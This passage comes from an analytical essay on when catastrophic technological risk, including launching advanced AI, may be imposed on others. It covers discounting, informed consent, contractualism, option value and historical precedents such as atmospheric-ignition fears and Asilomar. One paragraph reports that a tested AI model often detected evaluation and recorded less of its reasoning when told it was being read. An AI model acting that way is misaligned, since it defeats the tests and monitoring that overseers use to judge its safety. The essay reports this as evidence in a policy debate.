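*What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4*, a synopsis by one of the experts who reviewed the draft for OMB, reports that most reviewers thought the changes to scope and discounting were ill-advised. Trump's executive order of 31 January 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025), directed OMB to revoke the 2023 version and reinstate the 2003 version, which restored the domestic focus. The same order required the total cost of that fiscal year's new regulations, after repeals, to be well below zero. That cap counts only costs and savings, so a regulation's benefits to the people it protects, even Americans,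 don't help it fit under the cap.

A government can reasonably focus on its own citizens when deciding whom to help, because it spends their money and answers to them, and other governments can look after their own people. But these reasons are a poor basis for deciding whom to harm. Hardly anyone thinks a factory may poison a river as long as the river flows out of the country. And if a technology could kill everyone, other governments cannot protect their people from a launch they have no power to stop.

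### Late harms and unmeasured ones

Analysts give future people less weight when they apply a discount rate, which marks down costs and benefits by a set percentage for each year they lie in the future. The 2003 version of Circular A-4 uses rates of 3 and 7 per cent but lets agencies also try a lower rate when effects fall on later generations. The 2023 version set a default of 2 per cent. A harm valued at $1 million a century from now counts today as about $138,000 at 2 per cent, $52,000 at 3 per cent and $1,150 at 7 per cent.

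Economists often break the rate into parts:

discount rate = δ + η × g

Here g is the growth rate of people's consumption, η measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer, and δ discounts wellbeing merely because it comes later. If our descendants will be rich, it makes sense to count a dollar of theirs for less. But that reason doesn't apply in the case that worries the authority, a disaster that makes people steadily poorer. Then g would be negative, and with δ at zero the discount rate would be negative too, so later losses would count for more than present ones. δ is harder to defend. Most philosophers who have considered it think that a death matters just as much in 2126 as in 2026.

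An analyst can also leave a harm out because its size is uncertain. In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the illness and deaths that its air pollution rules prevent, saying the old figures conveyed too much certainty. It would still count the tons of pollution avoided. As Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026) explains, the Clean Air Act largely has the agency set its standards without weighing industry's costs against the dollar value of health, so the change need not weaken them. But the dollar totals will now include the costs to industry and omit the benefits to people who would have fallen ill.

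Uncertainty about the size of a harm does not make zero a good estimate. OMB's 2023 guidance suggested a better method, threshold analysis, in which officials calculate how large an unmeasured effect would have to be to change the decision. Say a rule costs $300 million more than its measured benefits, and the agency values a life saved at $10 million. The rule is then worthwhile if it prevents at least 30 deaths. Officials may be able to judge whether that is likely even if they cannot estimate the number of deaths.

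This kind of analysis measures value by what people would pay, so animals have no standing of their own in it. A hen's suffering counts only if somebody would pay to prevent it.

Nobody knows how to test whether an AI system is conscious. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* proposes an easier question, whether a system has any states that would feel good or bad if it were conscious. Sharks lack the cells needed to tell colours apart, so we can be sure they do not experience colour even if we do not know whether they experience anything. Developers could likewise rule out suffering in some AI systems without knowing whether those systems are conscious. Where they cannot rule it out, making a system safe conflicts with treating it decently. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain, whose makers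 confine her, watch her, test her in simulated situations without telling her, and alter her goals. These are ordinary ways to make an AI system safe, but they would be grave wrongs if Emma has moral interests. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay building such systems until they have resolved the conflict.

### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

Circular A-4 covers regulations, so it would not apply to a weapons test. The physicists who met in Berkeley in the summer of 1942 also had no procedure for the question Edward Teller raised there. Teller feared that the heat of an atomic bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and that the energy they released would cause more fusion until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the meeting, took this seriously enough to travel to Michigan to tell his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton. Hans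 Bethe soon found mistakes in Teller's assumptions and concluded that the atmosphere would not ignite.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in the Los Alamos report mentioned earlier, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, dated August 1946. By then the United States had exploded five atomic bombs. A fire spreads only if it heats new fuel faster than it loses heat. The three physicists compared the energy that fusing nitrogen could release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation, and found that the loss was always greater. They judged it "unreasonable to expect" that the reaction could spread. They asked for further work because the argument was complex and had a poor experimental basis.

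Accounts differ on how much risk the project's leaders would have accepted. The novelist Pearl Buck, who published an interview with Compton in 1959, wrote that he had decided to stop the project if the chance of destroying the Earth was more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance came out slightly lower. Bethe later rejected this story, saying that the physicists had never arrived at a probability because they had shown that ignition was impossible. The 1946 report contains no such figure. Compton's memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), describes a stricter standard, under which nobody should build the bombs without a firm conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea.

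If the threshold was real, it was less cautious than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of killing them all means about 7,000 expected deaths, not counting people who might have been born later.

It is also doubtful that a single calculation could ever establish so small a risk. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that the argument for a low probability may itself contain an error:

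P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose the risk of disaster is zero if a safety argument is sound and 1 per cent if it has a serious flaw, and that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw. The risk is then 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million, over three times Compton's supposed limit. Physicists of the time did make serious errors. In March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb on Bikini Atoll that its designers expected to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would stay inert. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat.

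The people building the bomb also judged the risk that it would ignite the atmosphere. On the eve of the test, Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether this would happen and, if so, whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. Nobody outside the project had a say. The war explains much of this, since a public debate would have told the enemy about the bomb. But Germany, whose own bomb project had been the original reason for haste, surrendered two months before the test. Even in secret, the project's leaders could have asked physicists who had no part in building the weapon to try to refute the risk calculation.

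### Tests for imposing a risk

If reckless people can wrong those they endanger without hurting anyone, as suggested earlier, then people may have been wronged even though the atmosphere could not have caught fire. There must also be conditions for exposing others to a risk that do not depend on the outcome. Van de Poel lists several that philosophers have proposed.

Under the traditional net-benefit test in risk analysis, a risk is acceptable if the expected benefits exceed the expected harms. A stricter version also requires that no other way of reaching the same ends would do better. Suppose a factory saves a million customers $100 each but exposes 500 neighbours to a 1 per cent chance of death. The customers gain $100 million. On average five neighbours will die, a loss of $50 million if each life is valued at $10 million, so the factory passes. Yet the neighbours bear the whole risk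 and get nothing. Economists sometimes reply that the customers could compensate the neighbours and still come out ahead, but this doesn't help the neighbours unless the customers actually pay them.

Requiring informed consent would protect people who live near a nuclear test, because each of them could refuse. Consent suits medicine because a patient can decline an operation without stopping anyone else from having it. People near a test can't individually avoid breathing the air, so respecting one person's refusal would mean cancelling the test.

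Sven Ove Hansson's test falls between these two. He proposes that exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of "an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to her advantage". Drivers, for example, endanger one another, but they all gain from being able to travel. The factory fails this test unless the neighbours share in its earnings or benefit from similar risks that others run for them. The test seems to be a better explanation of why ordinary risks are acceptable than any rule about the size of each risk.

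If the authority applied Hansson's test, it would look at who would get the cures. If only rich countries could afford them, the launch would fail the test. It might pass if everyone had access, though a healthy person who wants nothing from the technology could still ask what the advantage was. The harder problem is that a launch happens only once. A system of shared risks is fair partly because people take turns being in danger, and because those who escape one accident go on enjoying the benefits. People cannot take turns in a single gamble with everyone's lives, and future people cannot impose risks on us in return for those we impose on them.

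Kritika Maheshwari and Sven Nyholm add the condition that imposing a risk is acceptable only if it doesn't give the person imposing it arbitrary power over which safe options others have. A company that could launch whenever it liked would fail this test even if it was careful, much as a slave with a kind master is still a slave. The company would come closer to passing if courts, legislatures or the public could stop the launch. Unlike the net benefit test, this condition takes into account that the few men who decided in the wartime case would have been free to make a worse decision. But it doesn't set a limit on how much risk is acceptable, and a fully accountable government might still take reckless risks.

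The last condition is that the harm could be reversed, repaired or compensated. A launch that could kill everyone fails this condition because no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. But people who die in traffic accidents cannot receive compensation either, so the condition would also forbid driving if we applied it strictly. It works better as a reason for extra caution than as a requirement.

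### Does everyone get a veto?

Of these tests, consent gives the most weight to the individual, but it also has the most obvious problems. If everyone at risk has to agree, one person can block a bridge, an airport or a vaccine factory. Infants and people not yet born cannot consent at all. Häggström accepts that a universal veto would amount to a ban and asks for the consent of a solid majority instead.

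If 70 per cent of passengers vote to let the taxi jump the drawbridge, the other 30 per cent still have not agreed to it. Their complaint may be weaker, because they had a say and lost under a fair procedure, but the majority cannot waive their claims for them. The vote does provide some assurance that the decision isn't arbitrary. Häggström's proposal therefore has more to do with non-domination than with consent.

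Another reply is that people need to consent only to a system of rules, not to each risk taken under it. Drivers, for example, accept the highway code and do not negotiate with every pedestrian. But few people have ever had a real chance to refuse the system they live under, so the problem of consent applies to the system too. Defenders then usually appeal to what people would accept if they were reasonable and well informed, which is hard to tell apart from asking whether the system is fair.

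If a healthy person can veto a launch, a dying patient might claim a veto over waiting. Both options would then be blocked, but one of them has to happen, so the outcome would depend on which counts as the default. Supporters of consent reply that the disease, not waiting, exposes the patient to risk. The veto therefore relies on the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which the authority was already unsure about. For a risk that nobody can escape, it seems more promising to treat refusal as a serious reason against going ahead, but one that a strong enough justification can override. A later section discusses how institutions could let outsiders register their refusal.

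### A million tiny risks

Contractualism seems useful for working out what would justify overriding someone's refusal, since it requires that an act be justifiable to each person separately. But contractualists disagree about what a person exposed to a risk can complain about.

Suppose a chemical plant exposes each of a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, and that the risks are independent. The chance that at least one of them dies is

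1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63.

Ex ante contractualism judges complaints by people's prospects beforehand. Each person the plant puts at risk then has only a tiny complaint, which a modest benefit such as cheaper medicine could outweigh. Ex post contractualism judges complaints by how people end up. Someone will probably die, and losing one's life is a far graver complaint than paying more for medicine, so the plant looks impermissible.

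The ex post view is hard to accept, because almost every large project kills someone. Johann Frick defends the ex ante view in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015) with a case about vaccines. A virus will kill a million children unless a government produces one of two vaccines. The first will save every child but leave each with a paralysed leg. The second gives each child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying. If the government chooses the second, about a thousand children will die, and a child who dies has a much stronger complaint than one with a paralysed leg. Yet a parent who cared only about their own child could well choose the second vaccine, and if every parent would, it is strange to say that the government wrongs the children by choosing it too.

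Critics worry that the ex ante view permits too much. A lottery could select a few people for fatal medical experiments that save enough lives to improve everyone's chance of survival, and nobody would have a complaint before the draw. Frick answers that a policy must be justifiable at every stage. After the draw, the person selected can object that the doctors would be killing her for the sake of others. The vaccine programme never reaches a stage at which someone knowingly sacrifices a particular child.

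Marc Fleurbaey and Alex Voorhoeve raise a different objection. Suppose we know that exactly one person in the million will die, though not who. If we learned the person's name, whatever it was, we would think that person's complaint decisive. We therefore already know what we would decide with full information, and it seems perverse to decide otherwise because we lack a name. This is a strong argument when a death is certain. A defender of the ex ante view has to say that it matters whether we can identify the person who will die. Many people feel this about trapped miners but find it hard to justify.

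In a variant of the example, the million people live or die together, perhaps because the danger is a single explosion that would kill them all.

| | Independent risks | All die together |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's risk of death | 1 in a million | 1 in a million |
| Expected number of deaths | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that anyone dies | about 63% | 0.0001% |
| Chance that everyone dies | practically zero | 0.0001% |

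Each person's risk is the same in both columns, so the ex ante view gives no obvious basis for distinguishing the two cases. If the three-in-a-million limit was real, then on that view each person alive in 1945 had about as strong a complaint as an American today has against the ordinary risk of dying in traffic over roughly nine days. That does not seem to explain adequately what would have been wrong with risking the end of the world.

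On the ex post view, independent and shared risks do differ, but the implication is unwelcome. Independent risks will probably produce a victim, while a shared risk will almost certainly produce none. If the explosion happens, a million complaints weigh no more than one, because contractualists do not add complaints together. A contractualist who discounted complaints by the chance that anyone will have one would therefore object far more to the scattered deaths than to the possible catastrophe.

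Someone who dies along with everyone else loses more than someone whose friends and family live on, because they also lose their children, their friends and any hope that what they worked for will survive. Samuel Scheffler has argued that much of what people value depends on their confidence that others will live after them. This strengthens each person's complaint against a shared disaster, but the complaint is still small if it is discounted for a one-in-a-million risk.

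Frick thinks justifiability to each person is one part of morality and does not rule out other reasons. In *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017), he argues that humanity's survival is valuable for its own sake. This value distinguishes a risk to everyone from a risk to a thousand people, but it comes from outside contractualism. Critics can fairly ask why, if such a value may count in the first case, the number of deaths should not count in the second.

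The puzzle mostly concerns very small risks. If the chance of disaster were 10 per cent, each person would have a grave complaint on the ex ante view, and cheap medicine would not come close to outweighing it. Only people who stood to gain a great deal, such as the dying, might find the gamble acceptable for themselves.

### People who would not otherwise exist

All these complaints belong to living people. It is less clear whether future people can have complaints, because of the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

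Suppose the authority can launch either a cheap version of its technology or a careful one. The cheap version makes people richer now, but two centuries later it poisons the soil, and everyone born after that dies at 40. As explained earlier, a choice this large also affects who is born. After two centuries, the two versions will probably have led to entirely different populations, say a billion people who live to 40 under the cheap version and a different billion who live to 80 under the careful one.

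Choosing the cheap version seems clearly wrong. But the people who die at 40 have lives worth living, and they would never have been born under the careful version. If an act can wrong people only by making them worse off than they would otherwise have been, choosing the cheap version wrongs none of them.

On the impersonal view, a world in which a billion people live to 80 is better than one in which a billion live to 40, even if the two populations are different people. The view is harder to apply when the choice also changes how many people there will be. Adding up everyone's wellbeing leads to the repugnant conclusion. Averaging it has the strange implication that creating someone with an excellent life makes things worse if everyone else's life is slightly better.

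Under a strict person-affecting view, by contrast, people in the twenty-third century have no complaint, and the authority may choose the cheap version if it is better for people now. Some defenders accept this, but it is a serious drawback, since the view would permit almost any damage that takes long enough to arrive. Bostrom's calculation of when to launch superintelligence also leaves these future people out, but because he deliberately limited its scope to people now alive.

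Other philosophers have argued that wrongs have victims, but that the victims need not be worse off overall. Elizabeth Harman has argued that an act harms people if it causes them to be in a bad state, such as pain or early death, even if they would not have existed without it. On this view, the person dying at 40 has a claim against whoever let the poison into the soil. One objection is that everyone falls ill at some point, so all parents would harm their children by having them. Harman can reply that the benefits of life justify this harm when parents have no way to avoid it. The authority could have avoided the poison, but only by causing different people to exist, and the two sides disagree about whether that counts as a better alternative.

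The problem hardly arises in the near term, because most of the people a launch would endanger over the next few decades are already alive. If the launch went wrong, the authority would make them worse off in the ordinary sense.

Extinction raises a separate difficulty because it leaves no future victims. On the impersonal view, the absence of future people is by far the largest part of the loss. On Harman's account, as on the strict person-affecting view, people who are never born suffer no harm. OMB's 2023 guidance did not address this question when it suggested that an analysis of a possible catastrophe might count the future generations "who would be affected". An authority that protected future people only by respecting their claims would take great care not to leave them poisoned soil, but those claims would give it no reason to make sure that they are born.

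## When does irreversibility make waiting worthwhile?

Henry Smyth argued that a decision to hold back from the hydrogen bomb would be easier to reverse than a decision to go ahead. Twenty-five years later, economists worked out how much this kind of asymmetry should count. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, Arrow and Fisher (1974) considered developments that would permanently destroy a natural area. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. Planners could still build the road later if they kept the forests, which they could not bring back once the road was built.

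Analysts often deal with uncertainty by replacing each unknown quantity with its average. Henry proved that this leads to irreversible decisions too often, even for someone who isn't averse to risk, because the averages leave out the chance that planners will know more by the time they have to decide.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Suppose that launching the authority's technology would bring 10 points of benefit over the next ten years. After that, it would be worth 100 points if it turned out to be safe and −100 if it did not. The authority thinks it is 60 per cent likely to be safe. Never launching is worth 0. Suppose also, for now, that the authority is sure about morality and unsure only about the facts.

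| | First ten years | Later, if safe (0.6) | Later, if dangerous (0.4) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 10 | 100 | −100 | 30 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then launch | 0 | 100 | −100 | 20 |
| Wait, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 100 | 0 | 60 |

If the authority waits and learns nothing, it will launch anyway, having lost the early benefits. If it learns whether the technology is safe, it will launch only a safe one, and waiting is worth twice as much as launching now.

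Quasi-option value is the extra value that keeping a choice open has when one expects to learn more before making it. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, defines it as the value of waiting with learning minus the value of waiting without it, which here is 60 − 20 = 40. Quasi-option value cannot be negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore what they learn.

*Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1985) describes this value as a tax that corrects the mistake of ignoring the prospect of learning. An authority that made this mistake would compare 30 for launching with 20 for waiting, and would launch. Subtracting 40 points for destroying the option would lower the launch's score to −10, and the authority would wait. But an analyst who has worked out the last row of the table has already allowed for learning, so adding 40 points to the 60 for waiting would count it twice.

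The authority should give up at most 30 points for research, not the full 40. Without research, its best choice is to launch now and score 30, and research raises its best score to 60. If the research used up 35 points, waiting would score 25 and the authority should launch. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) draws this distinction between quasi-option value and the value of information in the decision as a whole.

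Investment theorists use "option value" in yet another sense. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck use it to mean the net gain from being able to postpone an investment, which in this example also happens to be 30. Fisher (1997) argued in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* that the two concepts were equivalent, but later work, which Traeger extends, showed that they differ. Anyone who cites "option value" in favour of a delay should therefore say which quantity they mean.

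### When waiting wins

The OECD lists uncertainty, irreversibility and the opportunity to learn more as the three ingredients of quasi-option value. How much of each the authority needs to justify waiting depends on the probabilities and payoffs in its particular case.

Research may fail to settle the matter. If the truth emerges with probability q, waiting is worth

60q + 20(1 − q) = 20 + 40q,

which is more than 30 only if q is above 0.25. The research can also give the wrong answer. Suppose that after ten years the authority gets a verdict of "safe" or "dangerous" that is correct with probability a. If it follows the verdict, waiting is worth 60a − 40(1 − a), so the verdict has to be right more than 70 per cent of the time to justify the delay. A verdict that is right 60 per cent of the time or less is worthless, even if the research is free, because the authority would do at least as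 well by launching whatever the verdict was.

Delay may also permanently prevent a launch, for example because the engineers disperse or the public turns against the technology. If the authority is certain to learn the truth but has a probability c of never being able to launch afterwards, waiting is worth 60(1 − c), which beats launching now only if c is below one half. The two risks compound, so if the authority has only an even chance of learning the truth, c has to be below a quarter.

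In *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, MichaelA (2023) stresses that reversibility is a matter of degree. Suppose the authority could shut down a dangerous technology after ten years, at a loss of k points. If the danger became clear in time, launching now would be worth 70 − 0.4k, and waiting would be better only if k were more than 25. Launching now would also be best if the early benefits were above 40 points instead of 10, even if waiting was sure to reveal the truth. Arrow and Fisher claimed only that irreversibility reduces the net benefits of a step, not that irreversible steps are always wrong.

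MichaelA adds that delay can be worthwhile even without learning if the action itself improves in the meantime. If ten years of research made the technology 80 per cent likely to be safe, waiting would be worth 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60, the same as if the authority had learned whether it was safe. Waiting would be better even if research raised the probability of safety only from 60 to just over 65 per cent. This benefit is not quasi-option value, because engineers can make a technology safer without being able to tell whether it is safe. Supporters of a pause often have both benefits in mind.

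Many decisions are about how much to do rather than whether to do it. Epstein (1980), in *Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty*, imagines a planner who can pave some farmland now and more later. The more the planner will learn before the later decision, the less land it makes sense to pave at first. But Epstein found no such general result for someone deciding how much to save, or for a firm deciding how much machinery to buy. One reason is that a saver who expects to invest more wisely later may feel richer and spend more now.

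Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that the exceptions to the effect are special and probably not important in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* describes one, which arises when people are very reluctant to consume more in one period and less in another. Better prospects of learning always strengthen the case for waiting when a launch is all-or-nothing, but they may not when an institution is choosing how fast to expand a technology.

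Irreversibility can even favour doing more at the start. Viscusi (1985), in *Environmental policy choice with an uncertain chance of irreversibility*, found that the risk of being unable to scale a policy back later is a reason to start smaller, while the risk of being unable to expand it is a reason to start larger. When both risks are present, the effect can go either way. The authority is in roughly this position if it could lose the chance to launch by waiting.

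### Learning by waiting and learning by doing

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone builds anything. Fisher and Hanemann called this independent learning and contrasted it with dependent learning, in which only the development itself produces the information. A company finds out whether there is oil off the California coast by drilling exploratory wells. Biologists can find out whether the plants in a forest have medicinal uses without cutting any of it down. Fisher and Hanemann thought most environmental decisions resembled the forest example, since people were mainly unsure what they might lose by developing a place.

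The case for waiting can disappear when learning depends on acting. Charlier's *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène* shows this for the release of genetically modified organisms. In the authority's case, if it could learn the truth only by launching, waiting would be worth 20 and launching 30.

But an institution may be able to learn by acting on a small scale. Suppose that the authority could launch at 5 per cent of full scale, with 5 per cent of the gains and losses, and that this would reveal whether the technology was safe. It would gain half a point at once. If the technology was safe, the authority would expand it and gain 100, and if not it would lose 5. The trial would be worth 0.5 + 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 5 = 58.5, almost as much as learning the truth without risking a loss. Fisher and Hanemann therefore ask how much development is needed to obtain the information. For a technology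 that could kill everyone, the harder question is whether a small trial limits the harm, because one escaped organism or AI system might be enough to cause the disaster.

Many people in AI fear that the important evidence will arrive too late. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI will kill everyone at about 50 per cent. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) explains that he means this figure to reflect how many of the most basic disputes about AI and its safety remain unresolved, not as a precise estimate. He does not expect researchers to resolve them before it is too late to change course, and concludes that it is time to pause AI development.

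This is a good argument against going ahead and planning to stop once the danger is clear, but it does not show that a pause would settle the disputes. With a 50 per cent chance of disaster in the example, launching now is worth 10 points, waiting is worth 50 if the authority learns the truth and 0 if it does not. A pause would therefore need at least a one-in-five chance of revealing the truth to match launching now. In this example, a disaster is no worse than success is good, which hardly anyone believes about human extinction. If a disaster scored −1,000, launching now would be worth −440, and the authority should refuse whether or not it expected to learn. But unless it eventually learned something or made the technology safer, it would never have a reason to end the pause.

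It is therefore crucial whether a pause would teach us enough, and current testing methods give some grounds for pessimism. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that researchers who tested OpenAI's Astra model found that it could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it that someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and the company released it anyway. Evidence from such tests may not be accurate enough to justify waiting for it. However, researchers could use a pause to develop better tests, which they have little time to do while companies keep releasing new models.

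In *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, Nautilus interviews William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, two of the researchers who in October 2026 proposed a pause of perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train new frontier models and instead make chips that can only run existing ones. Scientists could keep studying existing models, which would be independent learning, but they could not train a more capable model to see whether new dangers appeared. How much they learned during the pause would depend on how closely the dangers of later systems resembled those of current ones.

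People also disagree about whether AI development would restart after a pause. In the authority's case, the chance of losing the option would have to reach one half before it outweighed learning that was certain to happen. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that progress depends on a huge flow of investment, which would be hard to restore after a pause broke it. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), Katja Grace thinks there is little risk of development stopping for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about something so valuable. She compares the worry to a person on fire refusing to have the flames put out in case they can never get warm again. Her argument is persuasive for a technology that people want badly, but a pause lasting generations would be almost as bad for people alive now as a permanent one.

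### Waiting for moral knowledge

The same reasoning can apply to moral doubt. Suppose the authority knows exactly what a launch would do, but has 60 per cent credence in a view on which the later effects are worth 100 points and 40 per cent in a view on which they are worth −100. If it can compare the two views' scores and might discover which view is right, the quasi-option value is again 40.

The earlier table of three moral views also shows how much it could be worth to learn which view is right. Under MEC, the best option had an expected score of 56.5. An authority that learned this before choosing would launch if the person-affecting view was right, wait if the impersonal view was right and renounce the technology if the rights-based view was right. Its expected score would be 0.45 × 100 + 0.25 × 100 + 0.30 × 50 = 85, so the discovery would be worth up to 28.5 points.

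Toby Ord and William MacAskill apply this idea to humanity as a whole. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord proposes that humanity first reduce its risk of destroying itself to a low level, then undertake a "long reflection" on what kind of future would be best. Humanity would wait until after this reflection to take steps that would lock in its course, such as remaking human nature. Ordinary life would go on in the meantime. MacAskill defends a similar period in *What We Owe the Future* (2022).

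Their rationale resembles Henry's argument about the forest. Earlier generations confidently accepted slavery and the subjection of women, and the present generation is probably making comparable mistakes. If people fixed their current values in place, through a world government or AI systems designed to enforce them, later generations might be unable to correct those mistakes. Civilisation could last for many millions of years, so a few centuries of thought would take little of that time.

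*Option and Non-Use Values of Environmental Assets* (1992) supports part of this with a formal model of conservation. It finds that uncertainty about what later people will prefer can be a powerful reason to conserve forests and other natural assets. Under certain conditions, this uncertainty has the same effect as a lower discount rate. But later people's preferences can change without becoming wiser, whereas the long reflection is supposed to improve people's moral judgement.

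It is hard to tell when moral learning has succeeded. An oil company can drill to find out whether there is oil, but no comparable event shows that the impersonal view is correct. Reflection can make people more confident in a mistake. Moral learning can also be slow. Quakers in Germantown, Pennsylvania, petitioned against slavery in 1688, but the Philadelphia Yearly Meeting did not forbid its members to own slaves until 1776. This suggests that an authority may not settle its moral doubts in ten years, although a decade may be long enough to find a bad argument or hear from people whom the officials had ignored.

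Some critics doubt that moral reflection would converge. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in a 2021 essay that there are many ways to idealise a person's judgement, that they may lead to different values, and that none of them is obviously the right one. Two people who start with different intuitions about the repugnant conclusion might each think carefully for a century and disagree more than when they began. If so, waiting would not give the authority a single answer to act on. Defenders of waiting can reply that people may agree that some futures are terrible without agreeing on which is best. Reflection would still help the authority avoid grave errors, though this aim would justify a shorter delay than the search for a final answer.

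A long reflection might also entrench the values of whoever managed it. Some institution would need enormous power to keep everyone from taking irreversible steps for centuries, and its officials would decide which steps counted as irreversible and which arguments were heard. The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2021 that a government strong enough to enforce such a pause might never give up its power. MacAskill calls this problem the lock-in paradox, since people would have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in of values. He favours a world with many different societies, free speech and free movement, so that people could compare ways of living and leave bad ones. This seems better than a single council of experts, but it makes irreversible steps harder to prevent, because any society might take them.

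### When technology changes the standard

Launching a technology can also change the moral ideas people later use to judge it. *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty* (Nickel, 2020) discusses the mechanical ventilator, drawing on the historian Robert Baker. By the 1960s, doctors could keep a patient's heart and lungs working for a long time after severe brain injury. Their oath required them to do everything they could for the sick, which they understood as preserving life. Neither doctors nor families knew whether switching off the ventilator would kill the patient, let the patient die, or do neither, if the patient was already dead. Transplant surgery made the question more urgent, because the patient's organs might save other people.

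In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed treating permanent loss of brain function as death. Most doctors and the public now accept that, in such cases, doctors may switch off the ventilator and use the organs if the family agrees. So technology changed what people meant by "dead" as well as what doctors could do.

In *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change*, Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel describe similar changes in other areas. The contraceptive pill helped shift public discussion of sex from chastity and fidelity towards autonomy and privacy. Home pregnancy tests, which arrived in the late 1970s, let women learn early and privately that they were pregnant, and some couples began to think of themselves as parents sooner. Nickel and colleagues argue that such technologies are disruptive partly because they make people unsure which of their moral ideas still apply.

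The case for waiting is more complicated when using a technology changes the standard for judging its value, as happened with the ventilator. In Arrow and Fisher's model, the planner does not yet know the value of the forest, but building the road does not change how that value is measured. Some moral questions about the ventilator became clear only after hospitals had used it, so moral learning can depend on acting, much as the search for oil does. An authority that waited ten years might spend that time debating the wrong questions.

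It does not follow that the authority should launch and let later generations judge, since people who have grown up with a technology may approve of it because it shaped their values. Suppose a launch led people to stop caring about privacy, and they later reported being content. Their contentment would be weak evidence that the launch was right, since they might have been just as content with the opposite values if the authority had refused. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) raises a related problem for individuals. When a choice will change what people value, they cannot fully determine from predictions about the outcome how good it will be.

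Doctors in 1950 would also have thought it good to save the lives that ventilators and transplants have saved, which is a better defence of the ventilator than the fact that people later approved of it. An institution could look for this kind of agreement between old and new standards. It could also introduce a technology gradually, so that people who remembered life without it could still object and be heard. Hospitals could revise their rules for ventilators one case at a time, which an authority could not do after a single irreversible launch.

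Nickel also asks whether it harms people to leave them morally uncertain. A doctor who does not know what she owes a patient cannot be sure of acting rightly, and the patient's family does not know what to expect of her. This would be a harm of launching that analysts rarely consider. But uncertainty can be a sign that people are thinking carefully or giving up a bad rule, and Nickel does not decide whether it is harmful in those cases. It seems best for the authority to treat such uncertainty as a real but temporary harm, far smaller than the possible disaster.

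### The pause at Asilomar

Biologists tried waiting in the 1970s, when they learned to join DNA from different species. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into a bacterium whose relatives live in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a cancer researcher, called him in 1971 to object, and Berg put off the experiment. By 1973 Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer had found a simple way to copy foreign genes in bacteria, which would soon let many laboratories do such work.

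In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They urged caution about a wider range of work with animal DNA but did not ask anyone to stop it. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

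About 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975. They agreed to resume most of the work under rules that were stricter for more dangerous experiments. Laboratories would use physical barriers and weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside the lab. The participants recommended postponing a few kinds of experiment, such as copying genes from highly dangerous microbes. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued detailed guidelines in June 1976.

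The case for waiting was strong by the standards of Arrow, Fisher and Henry. A bacterium that escaped and spread might be impossible to recall. The pause before the conference lasted only about seven months and covered a small part of biology, so it delayed few benefits. There was also little danger that another laboratory would go ahead during the pause, because few could yet do the work and their leaders knew one another.

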